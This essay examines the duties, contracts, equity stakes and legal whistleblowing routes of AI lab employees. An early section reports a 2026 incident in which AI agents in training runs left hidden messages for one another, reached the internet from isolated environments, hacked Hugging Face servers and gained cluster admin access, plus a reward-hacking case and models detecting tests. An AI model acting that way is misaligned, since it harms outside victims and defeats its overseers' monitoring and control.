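# Conflicting Duties and Reporting Routes for Employees of AI Labs

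## What employees of AI labs know, sign and owe

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees owe them confidentiality and a degree of loyalty. Employees must also obey the law, and some are hired specifically to stop dangerous models from hurting anyone. These duties usually don't conflict, but they do when an employee learns of a danger the company has kept secret and the obvious way to warn people would break an agreement the employee signed.

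A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. An internal channel is a reporting route within the company, such as a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. An external channel leads outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator, a support organisation or a journalist. Retaliation is harm an employer inflicts because someone reported, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids the employer to punish.

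### What the staff can see

Safety and research staff work with a model well before the public does. To find out how much damage it could do, a lab tests it without some of the safeguards in the released version. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, said that it runs its hardest cybersecurity tests without the classifiers (filtering software) that block high-risk requests in its products. Testers therefore learn what the system can do with those filters off, which customers never find out.

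AI labs have to disclose little of this knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders lack information. Government testing has not changed that much. The White House finalised a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models by the start of August 2026. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the standards were still confidential in September, and neither the companies nor the government had to publish the results or say who had taken part.

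Research staff also see how a model learns its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model receives a reward for succeeding at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it, including cheating. OpenAI found after the attack that this had happened in one of its own training runs. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running commands as it goes) had exploited a flaw to copy the program it should have rebuilt, and had received a high reward. A product launch would not have revealed this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" for the people who work with them. This affects how far anyone should trust a published safety score.

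Security staff and on-call engineers see the incident logs, which record alerts, outages and who decided what. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, has given the public an unusually full view of one lab's logs. In May and June 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs worked out how to leave one another messages in an internal software store and reach the internet from environments that should have had no connection. From 11 July, during a cybersecurity test, agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's solutions. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By 19 July the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.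 OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. It reports no effect on customer data.

People inside OpenAI had seen pieces of this weeks earlier. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the message board, and, Axios reports, the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Yet OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. So an insider's knowledge has limits too. An employee may have one odd log entry and not know whether it is trivial or the first sign of something serious. It would be natural to ask a knowledgeable friend at another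 organisation, but the agreements employees sign forbid this.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

### What they sign

Employment contracts in the United States are usually at-will, which means the employer can end the contract at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and the employee can leave just as freely. Britain, where OpenAI had 110 employees in 2025, does not have at-will employment. An employer there must give notice and, once the employee has served a qualifying period, must have a fair reason for dismissal.

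The employment contract comes with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the employee to share the employer's confidential information. It normally covers much more than trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The standard example at a lab is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the law protects them even if no one has signed an agreement. An embarrassing test result may not qualify as a trade secret, but the NDA will probably cover it anyway.

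A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the employer, even criticism based on public facts. Employees are usually asked to sign one when they leave, as they were at OpenAI until May 2024, when news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a court might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit can still silence people. This is known as a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they fear a punishment that may be unlawful or may never come.

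The equity plan is the document that involves the most money. Labs pay their staff partly in shares or share-like units, which vest (become the employee's own) over time. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a schedule common among technology companies, in which nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter does, and the rest vests over the next three years. An employee with an award of 20,000 shares who leaves after eleven months gets none of them, missing the 5,000 that would have vested a month later. Terms vary, and according to Coxon, the wait before anything vests at Anthropic is six months.

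Vested equity is shares the employee has already earned, but at a private company there is no stock exchange on which to sell them. The holder generally waits for a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026. *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, an article in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, reports that current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025. *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, reports that the company itself bought back almost $7 billion more in August 2026. Former employees could sell in that round as well, but a critic who has left can't count on being included in the next one, because a private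 company has a large say in when its staff can sell and who may take part.

Anthropic's staff are in a different position because the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires* (Compton, 2026) puts the reported holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early staff presumably hold far more than recent hires. They cannot sell everything at once. Insiders at a newly listed company normally accept a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists staged releases that continue past the company's results for the second quarter of its 2027 financial year. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can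 sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must do so 60 days ahead.

Wealth on this scale can make it easier or harder for an employee to challenge their company. An employee who has vested and sold their shares can afford a lawyer and a year without pay. One who is two months short of a vesting date, or whose wealth is still in shares that nobody outside the company can buy, has much more to lose in a dispute. Selling before speaking out doesn't remove the risk, because a sale just before one's own damaging disclosure could count as insider trading.

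The last two documents govern daily work. A security policy sets out who may see which information and which devices and apps they may use to discuss it. OpenAI cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers dispute its account. Such a policy can also limit what employees may say in a conversation that the company has approved. METR, a nonprofit, is an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a lab allows in to test its models or check its safety practice. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that when Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of the models). An Anthropic researcher explaining a safety problem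 to METR therefore has to know when the explanation would start to reveal a model's design.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and after the July attack the company said it would take its findings to two internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. The framework differs from the other documents in this section because it mainly describes the company's own conduct. Employees help carry it out by running tests before a launch, checking thresholds and briefing committees. An employee who sees the company skip a step knows that it has broken a public commitment, but will often have signed an agreement not to tell anyone.

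### Four sources of duty

The obligations of a lab employee come from the law, from the contract with the employer, from safety norms and from loyalty to colleagues.

Insider trading law applies regardless of what an employee has signed. An Anthropic engineer who hears in a meeting that a major launch will be delayed may not sell shares before the delay is public. Advance sales plans exist largely because of this restriction, and they also let managers talk more openly to staff about the business.

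AI lab employees owe their employer confidentiality by contract. Keeping it is routine and rarely troubles anyone's conscience. For example, a researcher at a conference changes the subject when a friend from a rival lab asks how the next model works.

Safety norms are the rules and habits of careful work. Some are written in a safety framework or an on-call manual, and others are what competent people in the field expect of one another. An engineer who gets an alert like the one of 27 June has to decide whether to halt an expensive test. The engineer must also record the decision clearly, either way, so that someone with a wider view can overrule it.

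No document sets out the loyalty that employees owe their colleagues. A researcher who finds an error in a teammate's evaluation the evening before a launch review might, out of ordinary decency, tell the teammate before the reviewers so that the teammate can correct it. The decision is harder if the error makes the model look safer than it is and the teammate asks the researcher to say nothing for a few days. Shared equity adds to the pressure to stay quiet, since a disclosure that hurts the company also hurts colleagues who hold its shares. At the reported value of Anthropic's staff holdings, a 10% fall in the share price would cost staff about $23 billion in total.

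The penalties for breaking these duties differ widely. An employer can dismiss someone within days for a breach of confidence, and can also sue. Colleagues can become unfriendly the same day. A person who neglects a safety norm by keeping quiet will often face no penalty until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then if nobody can show who knew. The law can favor either speaking up or staying silent, depending on what the employee discloses and to whom. For someone who is unsure how serious a danger is, wrongly staying silent nearly always carries a lighter penalty than wrongly speaking up.

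### Why the question became pressing

- 4 June 2024: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment.
- 11 July 2026: OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face in the middle of a cybersecurity test.
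- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported, he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

The 2024 signatories wrote mostly about future harms, and the four who then worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. By September 2026 there had been an actual attack with a victim, and current employees were speaking openly. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Members of Congress who seldom take part in debates about AI called for new rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

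Coxon's case was in some ways an easy one. He had been at Anthropic for four months, left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared the race would push it to do so. A general warning like that need not reveal anything confidential. It is much harder for an employee who has a specific test result or log entry, wants to keep the job, and has their savings in the company's shares. When these duties conflict, what can that employee do without breaching one of them or facing ruin?

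## When a conflict of duties becomes a double bind

The term "double bind" comes from psychiatry. *Toward a theory of schizophrenia* (Bateson, Jackson and colleagues, 1956) used it for a situation in which a person "can't win" whatever they do. Two demands conflict, the person is punished for breaking either one, and they can neither leave nor safely point out the conflict. Most conflicts at work are milder, because the employee can ask which duty comes first or break the lesser one with only minor consequences.

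### Bateson's conditions

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his three co-authors described a double bind as involving two or more people, one of whom they called the victim. The pattern has to recur until the victim expects it, so a single shock does not count. They mostly had a child and a parent in mind. At a lab, the counterparts would be an employee and the managers who decide pay, promotion and dismissal.

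The victim then receives a demand backed by punishment. It can take the form "do not do this, or I will punish you" or "if you do not do this, I will punish you". A company rule that staff must report safety problems or face discipline has the second form.

Another demand, also backed by punishment, conflicts with the first at a more abstract level. To explain these levels, Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, contrasts "The cat is on the mat," which is about a cat, with "My telling you where to find the cat was friendly," which is about the relationship between the speakers. He calls the second kind of message metacommunicative. People seldom put such messages into words, and even monkeys exchange them. At a San Francisco zoo, Bateson watched two monkeys go through the motions of a fight while both evidently understood that it was play.

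The 1956 paper gives an example of the two levels in conflict. A young man in hospital puts his arm around his visiting mother, and she stiffens. He takes his arm away, and she asks whether he doesn't love her any more. She is asking in words for the affection she has just punished with her body language. A research director does something similar when she asks everyone to bring her bad news and then stops inviting the people who do to planning meetings.

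The last demand is that the victim not escape. A child cannot leave the family, but an employee can resign, so this condition holds only partly at a lab. Resigning can still be expensive and may solve little, because the employee loses any unvested equity, the NDA still applies, and the danger remains.

Bateson and his colleagues also stressed that the victim cannot comment on the contradiction. They compared the victim to a Zen pupil whose master holds a stick over his head and threatens to strike him if he calls the stick real, calls it unreal or says nothing. The pupil can escape by reaching up and taking the stick. An employee does roughly the same by telling a manager that two instructions cannot both be followed, but whether that is safe depends on the manager.

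"Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" ends its list of conditions for a double bind by noting that once victims have learned to see the world in terms of double binds, almost any of the conditions can set off the same reaction as the full set. Staff who have watched two colleagues suffer for reporting a problem may likewise stay silent under a new manager who would have thanked them.

Bateson and colleagues proposed all this as a hypothesis about the cause of schizophrenia, and the hypothesis held up poorly. Researchers had trouble agreeing on which exchanges counted as double binds, and they found contradictory communication in many families where nobody had the illness. Twin and adoption studies pointed to a large inherited component. The theory also encouraged therapists to blame mothers.

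The description of the situation has held up better than the medical claim. "Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" suggested that double binds occur in normal relationships too, and scholars of organisations later used the idea to explain why some companies fail to learn from their mistakes. Companies have people with power over others, long-term working relationships, and official policies alongside unofficial signals about what actually gets rewarded. But an employee is an adult who can hire a lawyer or find another job. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far each condition holds at a given lab than to declare whether its staff are in a double bind.

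### Four situations that resemble it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a moral dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither duty outweighs the other. Suppose an evaluator has one night before a launch she cannot delay. She has time to test whether the model can help with biological weapons or whether it can help with cyberattacks, but not both, and colleagues are relying on her for both tests. Whichever she chooses, a serious danger goes unchecked. But she is not in a double bind, because nobody is threatening her and she can tell the whole company about the problem.

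Robert Kahn and his colleagues made "role conflict" a standard term in the study of workplaces with their 1964 work on stress at American employers. Role conflict arises when the people around an employee expect incompatible things. For example, a launch manager wants an engineer's test report on Friday, but the head of safety wants the same engineer to rerun every odd result, which will take until the following Wednesday. Neither expectation has to be a moral duty. If the engineer can meet with both of them and ask them to choose, the conflict may last only an afternoon. If asking would lead to a bad review for the engineer, the conflict starts to become a double bind.

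The philosopher Andrew Jameton, writing about nurses in 1984, described moral distress as knowing the right thing to do while the institution makes it almost impossible to do it. Suppose a safety researcher is sure that a model should not launch until her team has fixed a flaw. She says so at the review, but the managers overrule her, and she has no authority to stop the launch. She may feel moral distress even though her duties don't conflict. This could happen even at a company where speaking up is perfectly safe, because she could be heard and still have no power to decide.

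A conflict of interest involves only one duty and a private reason to neglect it. An evaluator who decides whether a model has passed a safety threshold has a reason to be lenient if their shares will gain value when the model launches. The usual remedy is to declare the interest and hand the decision to someone else, which is difficult at a lab where every qualified colleague also holds shares.

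### Whether duties can really conflict

Some philosophers deny that two real duties can ever conflict. If they are right, an employee who feels torn between a promise of confidentiality and a duty to warn has not yet worked out which one applies. To state their best-known argument, let A be "warn an outside evaluator about the flaw" and B be "keep the flaw confidential, as I promised".

1. I ought to do A.
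2. I ought to do B.
3. I cannot do both A and B.
4. If I ought to do each of two things, I ought to do both of them.
5. If I ought to do something, I can do it.
6. So I ought to do both A and B (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. So it is not the case that I ought to do both A and B (from 3 and 5).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. With O for "ought", they are O(A & B) and ¬O(A & B). Line 4 is the agglomeration principle, and line 5 is the principle that "ought implies can". The first three lines, which describe the conflict, are consistent by themselves and lead to a contradiction only when combined with these two principles.

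The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument that uses neither of them. Since I cannot do both, doing B means not doing A. Suppose that if an act is obligatory, whatever it necessarily involves is obligatory too. Then, because I ought to do B, I ought not to do A. But I also ought to do A, so the same act is both required and forbidden, which standard logics of obligation rule out. Most of the debate has been about the numbered argument, although the principles in this one are harder to give up.

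In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross offers a way to keep the principles and still explain why the employee feels torn. On his view, lines 1 and 2 can both describe a prima facie duty, which is one that would be my actual duty if no other morally important fact were involved. Only one can be my actual duty. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and come across the victims of an accident, I should help the victims. But I still have a prima facie duty to keep the promise, and I should make it up to my friend afterwards.

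Ross thought that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, and that the order reverses only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. An NDA that protects a lab's model weights is hardly trivial. But Ross also considered the duty not to harm people more binding than the duty to help them, and an engineer who built the flawed system might regard silence as taking part in the harm. Ross had no formula for weighing the promise against the duty not to harm. In his view, a person can reach at most a "considered opinion (it is never more)", and acting on it means taking a moral risk.

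Critics see this as a serious weakness, since people turn to moral theory for guidance. I think someone with one odd log entry has to live with that uncertainty, and Ross at least allowed that a person who acts reasonably on partial knowledge and turns out to be mistaken deserves no blame. He has more trouble with cases in which a single rule requires two incompatible actions. The evaluator with one night and two tests has the same duty to run each, and a duty cannot outweigh itself. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist answer that her actual duty is to run one test or the other. That sounds right for her, but less so for the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her children will live.

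Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, argued in 1965 that such conflicts are real and that line 4 is the mistake. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) reconstructs his reasoning. People who know they are in a conflict think they ought to do each thing, but never that they ought to do both. "Can" works the same way, since a person can do either thing but not both. Williams's example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander of legend, who had to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Only the circumstances made his duties as a commander and as a father incompatible. Williams thought that the duty a person fails to meet leaves a remainder, which shows up as justified regret or a need to make amends. On the view he opposed, as Fives (2024) explains, one of the duties would be defeated and cancelled.

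Beirlaen objects that giving up line 4 altogether goes too far, because ordinary reasoning depends on it. Suppose a lab's policy obliges a researcher to report a flaw either to her manager or to the hotline, and she ought not to tell her manager, who caused the flaw and would bury the report. Obviously she ought to use the hotline, but she can reach that conclusion only by combining the two duties, which Williams rules out. Beirlaen instead lets duties combine only when the person can fulfil both. The researcher can then conclude that she ought to use the hotline, and Agamemnon's case no longer produces a contradiction, although Beirlaen left the detailed axioms for later work.

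The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus also accepted real conflicts, and denied that they show a moral code to be faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024), she counted a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "prevent harm" pass this test because we can imagine a world in which keeping a promise never conflicts with preventing harm, even though the two sometimes clash in the actual world. She held that when they do, the duty a person fails to meet remains a duty, and guilt is appropriate even if the circumstances were nobody's fault. In 1996 she also rejected the principles behind the shorter argument, including the principle that an act cannot be both required and forbidden.

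Critics of this view focus on guilt. Even before Marcus's 1980 paper on dilemmas, McConnell (1978) argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that the appeal to guilt assumes what it is meant to prove, because guilt, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic, because the soldier will otherwise die, will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Someone who breaks an NDA to prevent a disaster might feel the same way about the promise. The critics seem to me to be right that bad feelings after a hard choice do not settle whether both duties were real.

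Working out which duty is stronger would not free an employee from a double bind. Suppose Ross is right and the duty to warn outweighs the promise. The employee now knows what to do, but the company can still dismiss her for doing it. An employer's demand can form part of a double bind even if it isn't a moral duty, as long as there is a penalty for refusing.

### Changing the rules

Marcus thought that we have a further duty "to arrange our lives and institutions so as to minimize or avoid dilemmas", a conclusion that does not depend on her view of guilt. She later conceded that this duty is demanding for individuals, since someone who avoids every possible conflict may also miss much of what makes a life worth living. It is more reasonable to expect this of a company, which writes its own policies and can change them quickly.

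It also suggests testing whether the rules that govern lab employees can be arranged so that the conflict need not arise. Marcus's standard of consistency is too lenient for this purpose, because almost any two workplace rules are compatible in some imaginable world. The test should be whether staff can obey both rules in circumstances that the people who wrote them ought to expect, and whether each rule still serves its purpose after they are rearranged.

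Suppose a researcher studies how well her lab monitors its own models, and she finds a monitoring gap, meaning something a model can do that the lab's tools neither record nor check. One policy requires her to report every monitoring gap through an online form, and not reporting one is a disciplinary offence. The security policy forbids putting anything sensitive in writing, and breaching it is grounds for dismissal. Each policy makes sense on its own, because the lab needs to know where its monitoring fails, and a written description of the gap would help an intruder, or an AI agent with access to company files, to act undetected.

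She breaks the security policy if she fills in the form and the reporting policy if she doesn't. She asks her manager which one to follow, and he tells her to use her judgement. At her next review, he writes that she struggles with ambiguity. If she resigns now, she will lose the compensation due to vest in three months, and the gap will remain.

Several obvious remedies fail. A speech from the chief executive about the importance of speaking up only increases the pressure to report. Scrapping the reporting policy would end the conflict but leave the company unaware of the gaps. Scrapping the security policy would also end it, but details of the company's blind spots would spread across shared documents and chat logs.

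Letting her report by word of mouth would allow her to obey both policies to the letter, but a spoken warning may never reach the people who need it. OpenAI's leaders handled an outage in early July 2026 without knowing about the message board that one of their teams had noticed in May. She would also have no proof that she had reported anything if the company later accused her of keeping quiet.

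A manager who welcomed her question would help a good deal, because her problem would then be an ordinary role conflict, which someone senior could settle. But the next researcher to find a gap would face the same two policies, perhaps under a different manager.

One change to the security policy removes the conflict, and the reporting policy stays the same. The company sets up a restricted register that only a few named people in safety and security can read. It then amends the security policy so that staff may put sensitive information in writing only in the register, and an entry there never counts as a breach. The online form now leads to the register. The researcher can report the gap in full without breaching the security policy. She no longer needs her manager to choose between the two policies, and she has a dated record of what she reported.

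The register gathers the company's weak points in one place, so it needs better protection than the documents it replaces. Staff may also distrust it at first. If Bateson was right that people still expect a double bind after some of its conditions have gone, the new wording will not bring in many reports until employees see the first few people use the register and keep their jobs.

The researcher signed the company's policies without knowing that they clashed, so she did not bring the conflict on herself in the way that someone does by making two promises they know to be incompatible. Some philosophers who otherwise reject moral dilemmas accept those that people create for themselves in that way. The company wrote both policies, probably in different departments, and was in a much better position than a new recruit to notice the clash.

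The amended policy covers only reports inside the company. If the named readers ignore her entry, the researcher must decide whether to tell someone outside. The register does not release her from her promise of confidentiality. The strength of that promise depends on what the law and her contract require her to keep secret.

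## Confidentiality and loyalty to the employer

A researcher who finds a gap in her lab's monitoring has good reason to keep the details private, even without an NDA or other written contract. American courts treat an employee as an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, and an agent may not pass on the employer's confidential information for her own benefit or a third party's. This duty continues after she leaves. However, the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of agency law, a summary that judges often rely on, allows an agent to reveal a confidence to protect a "superior interest" of her own or of someone else. Its example is an employer who is committing a crime or about to commit one. It is unclear whether a lawful danger to the public would also qualify.

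### What secrecy protects

Labs spend heavily to learn which training methods work, and a rival who hears that an expensive approach failed can save months. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with two companies in China. Warning a regulator has little in common with such theft, but both may begin with someone copying internal files to a private account, and a security team that sees the copying in a log can't tell whether the person is a thief or a whistleblower.

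Stolen weights do more lasting damage because the company cannot recall the copy, and the thief can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Staff therefore also have to keep less obvious details confidential, such as the layout of the internal network and who can approve a transfer of weights.

Dangerous abilities can also spread without anyone stealing a model's weights. Suppose a lab discovers a cheap way to make a model much better at finding flaws in software. If an employee publishes the method to prove that the lab has been reckless, groups with no safety staff can use it. Publishing test results carries a similar risk, because other people can reuse the prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen.

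Users also have an interest in confidentiality. An engineer who believes that a chatbot encourages self-harm may have thirty real conversations as evidence. Deleting the names won't hide the identity of a user who mentioned her town and her rare illness. The engineer would do better to describe the pattern, say how often it occurs, and leave the transcripts where they are.

### Secrecy that a company cannot waive

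A lab can release its staff from an NDA, but it cannot release them from secrecy that the government imposes.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule. An employee who shares controlled material without the necessary licence breaks the law even if her manager approved.

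Some labs also work for the military and intelligence agencies. Staff on classified projects need a security clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with the government. Giving classified information to a journalist or an uncleared outside evaluator can be a crime, whatever the motive. Cleared staff can still report to certain officials, such as an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), and federal law requires the government's own NDAs to mention whistleblower rights. Agencies do not always comply. Government Executive (2026) describes an inspector general's review of five NDAs at the National Security Agency. One contained some whistleblower language but lacked the required wording, and the other four did not mention whistleblower protections. Staff keep the right to report even if the NDA omits the wording, but someone who relies on the NDA alone will not learn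 that she has that right.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Contracts at the labs drew little public attention until Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release, but Kokotajlo refused to give up legal claims against the company and accept its new secrecy and non-disparagement terms.

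In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's agreement with departing employees. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that the agreement banned them from criticizing OpenAI for life, and that even acknowledging it existed would violate it. According to a Vox passage quoted in Futurism, anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Companies ordinarily pay severance in exchange for a departing employee's silence, but OpenAI was offering shares that employees had already earned.

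Because of the secrecy clause, former staff could not explain why they were saying nothing, and job candidates could not find out what they would have to sign on leaving.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to review their exit documents. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about an agreement of this kind, and a week barely meets that. One former employee found a lawyer and declined the first version. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him it could prevent him from selling them, which is nearly as bad for someone who can sell only in a tender offer.

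Estimates of what Kokotajlo risked differ, partly because shares in a private company have no market price. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million, while Time puts it at about $2 million. Kokotajlo thought it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign left him free to criticise the company, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still applied, so he could not have published a secret test result.

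On 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed. Signing them doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Five days later, according to NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

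OpenAI only partly retreated from its non-disparagement agreements. It released former staff from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so people whom the company had also promised not to criticise still could not criticise it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. The company's message also ruled out cancelling shares, but did not guarantee that critics could sell theirs in the next tender offer.

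By July a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to investigate. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the lawyer's letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements had barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for records of every request staff had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. The allegations came from one side's lawyer, and the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

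### Other labs and the hold of equity

The labs do not publish their full employment contracts, so outsiders learn the terms mostly from leaks, disputes and company statements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had used non-disparagement agreements with some departing staff. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised that future agreements would not stop people from raising such concerns.

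Meta has used such a clause against a critic years after she left. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a severance agreement in 2017. When she published a memoir about the company in March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator requiring her to stop promoting it. Her book was mainly about Facebook's conduct as a social network, but the case is also relevant to AI researchers at Meta.

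Equity can discourage employees from raising concerns even when no contract clause does. Wilson reports in *AI liquidity* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold US$14 billion of shares. An employee still waiting to sell may keep putting off a complaint until after the next tender offer.

Shareholders who speak out may also lose money if they succeed. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he had a large part of his life savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose a lot if Musk won.

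### Where the law overrides a contract

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing an NDA for that purpose, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The rule protects communication only with the SEC, but securities law covers more than accounting. If a lab tells investors that it has fixed a flaw and its own tests show otherwise, an employee may report this to the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards, and the complaint against OpenAI alleged similar terms.

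The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for revealing a trade secret in some circumstances (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). An employee may reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if she does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also include it in a sealed court filing. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, but an employer that leaves it out loses only the right to extra damages and legal fees from an employee it didn't notify. The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement.

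The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. They may discuss these with colleagues, a union, the National Labor Relations Board or the press. Engineers could tell a reporter, for example, that managers make them approve safety tests at the end of eighteen-hour shifts. But the act excludes supervisors, including many senior researchers, and offers little help to employees who raise dangers unrelated to their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for disloyalty because they had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Researchers who publicly call their lab's new model unsafe might lose in the same way unless they connect the complaint to their working conditions.

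California's Silenced No More Act, in effect since 2022, allows disclosure to anyone, including the public, but only about unlawful acts in the workplace. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) explains that an employer may not use a non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement to prevent such disclosures, and that the agreement must state that they remain allowed. Harassment and discrimination are the usual examples, but the act also covers other conduct that an employee has reason to believe is unlawful. Gantt adds that California's 2025 law on frontier AI also stops companies from using contracts to block the reports it protects.

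### Whether trade-secret immunity covers a lawful danger

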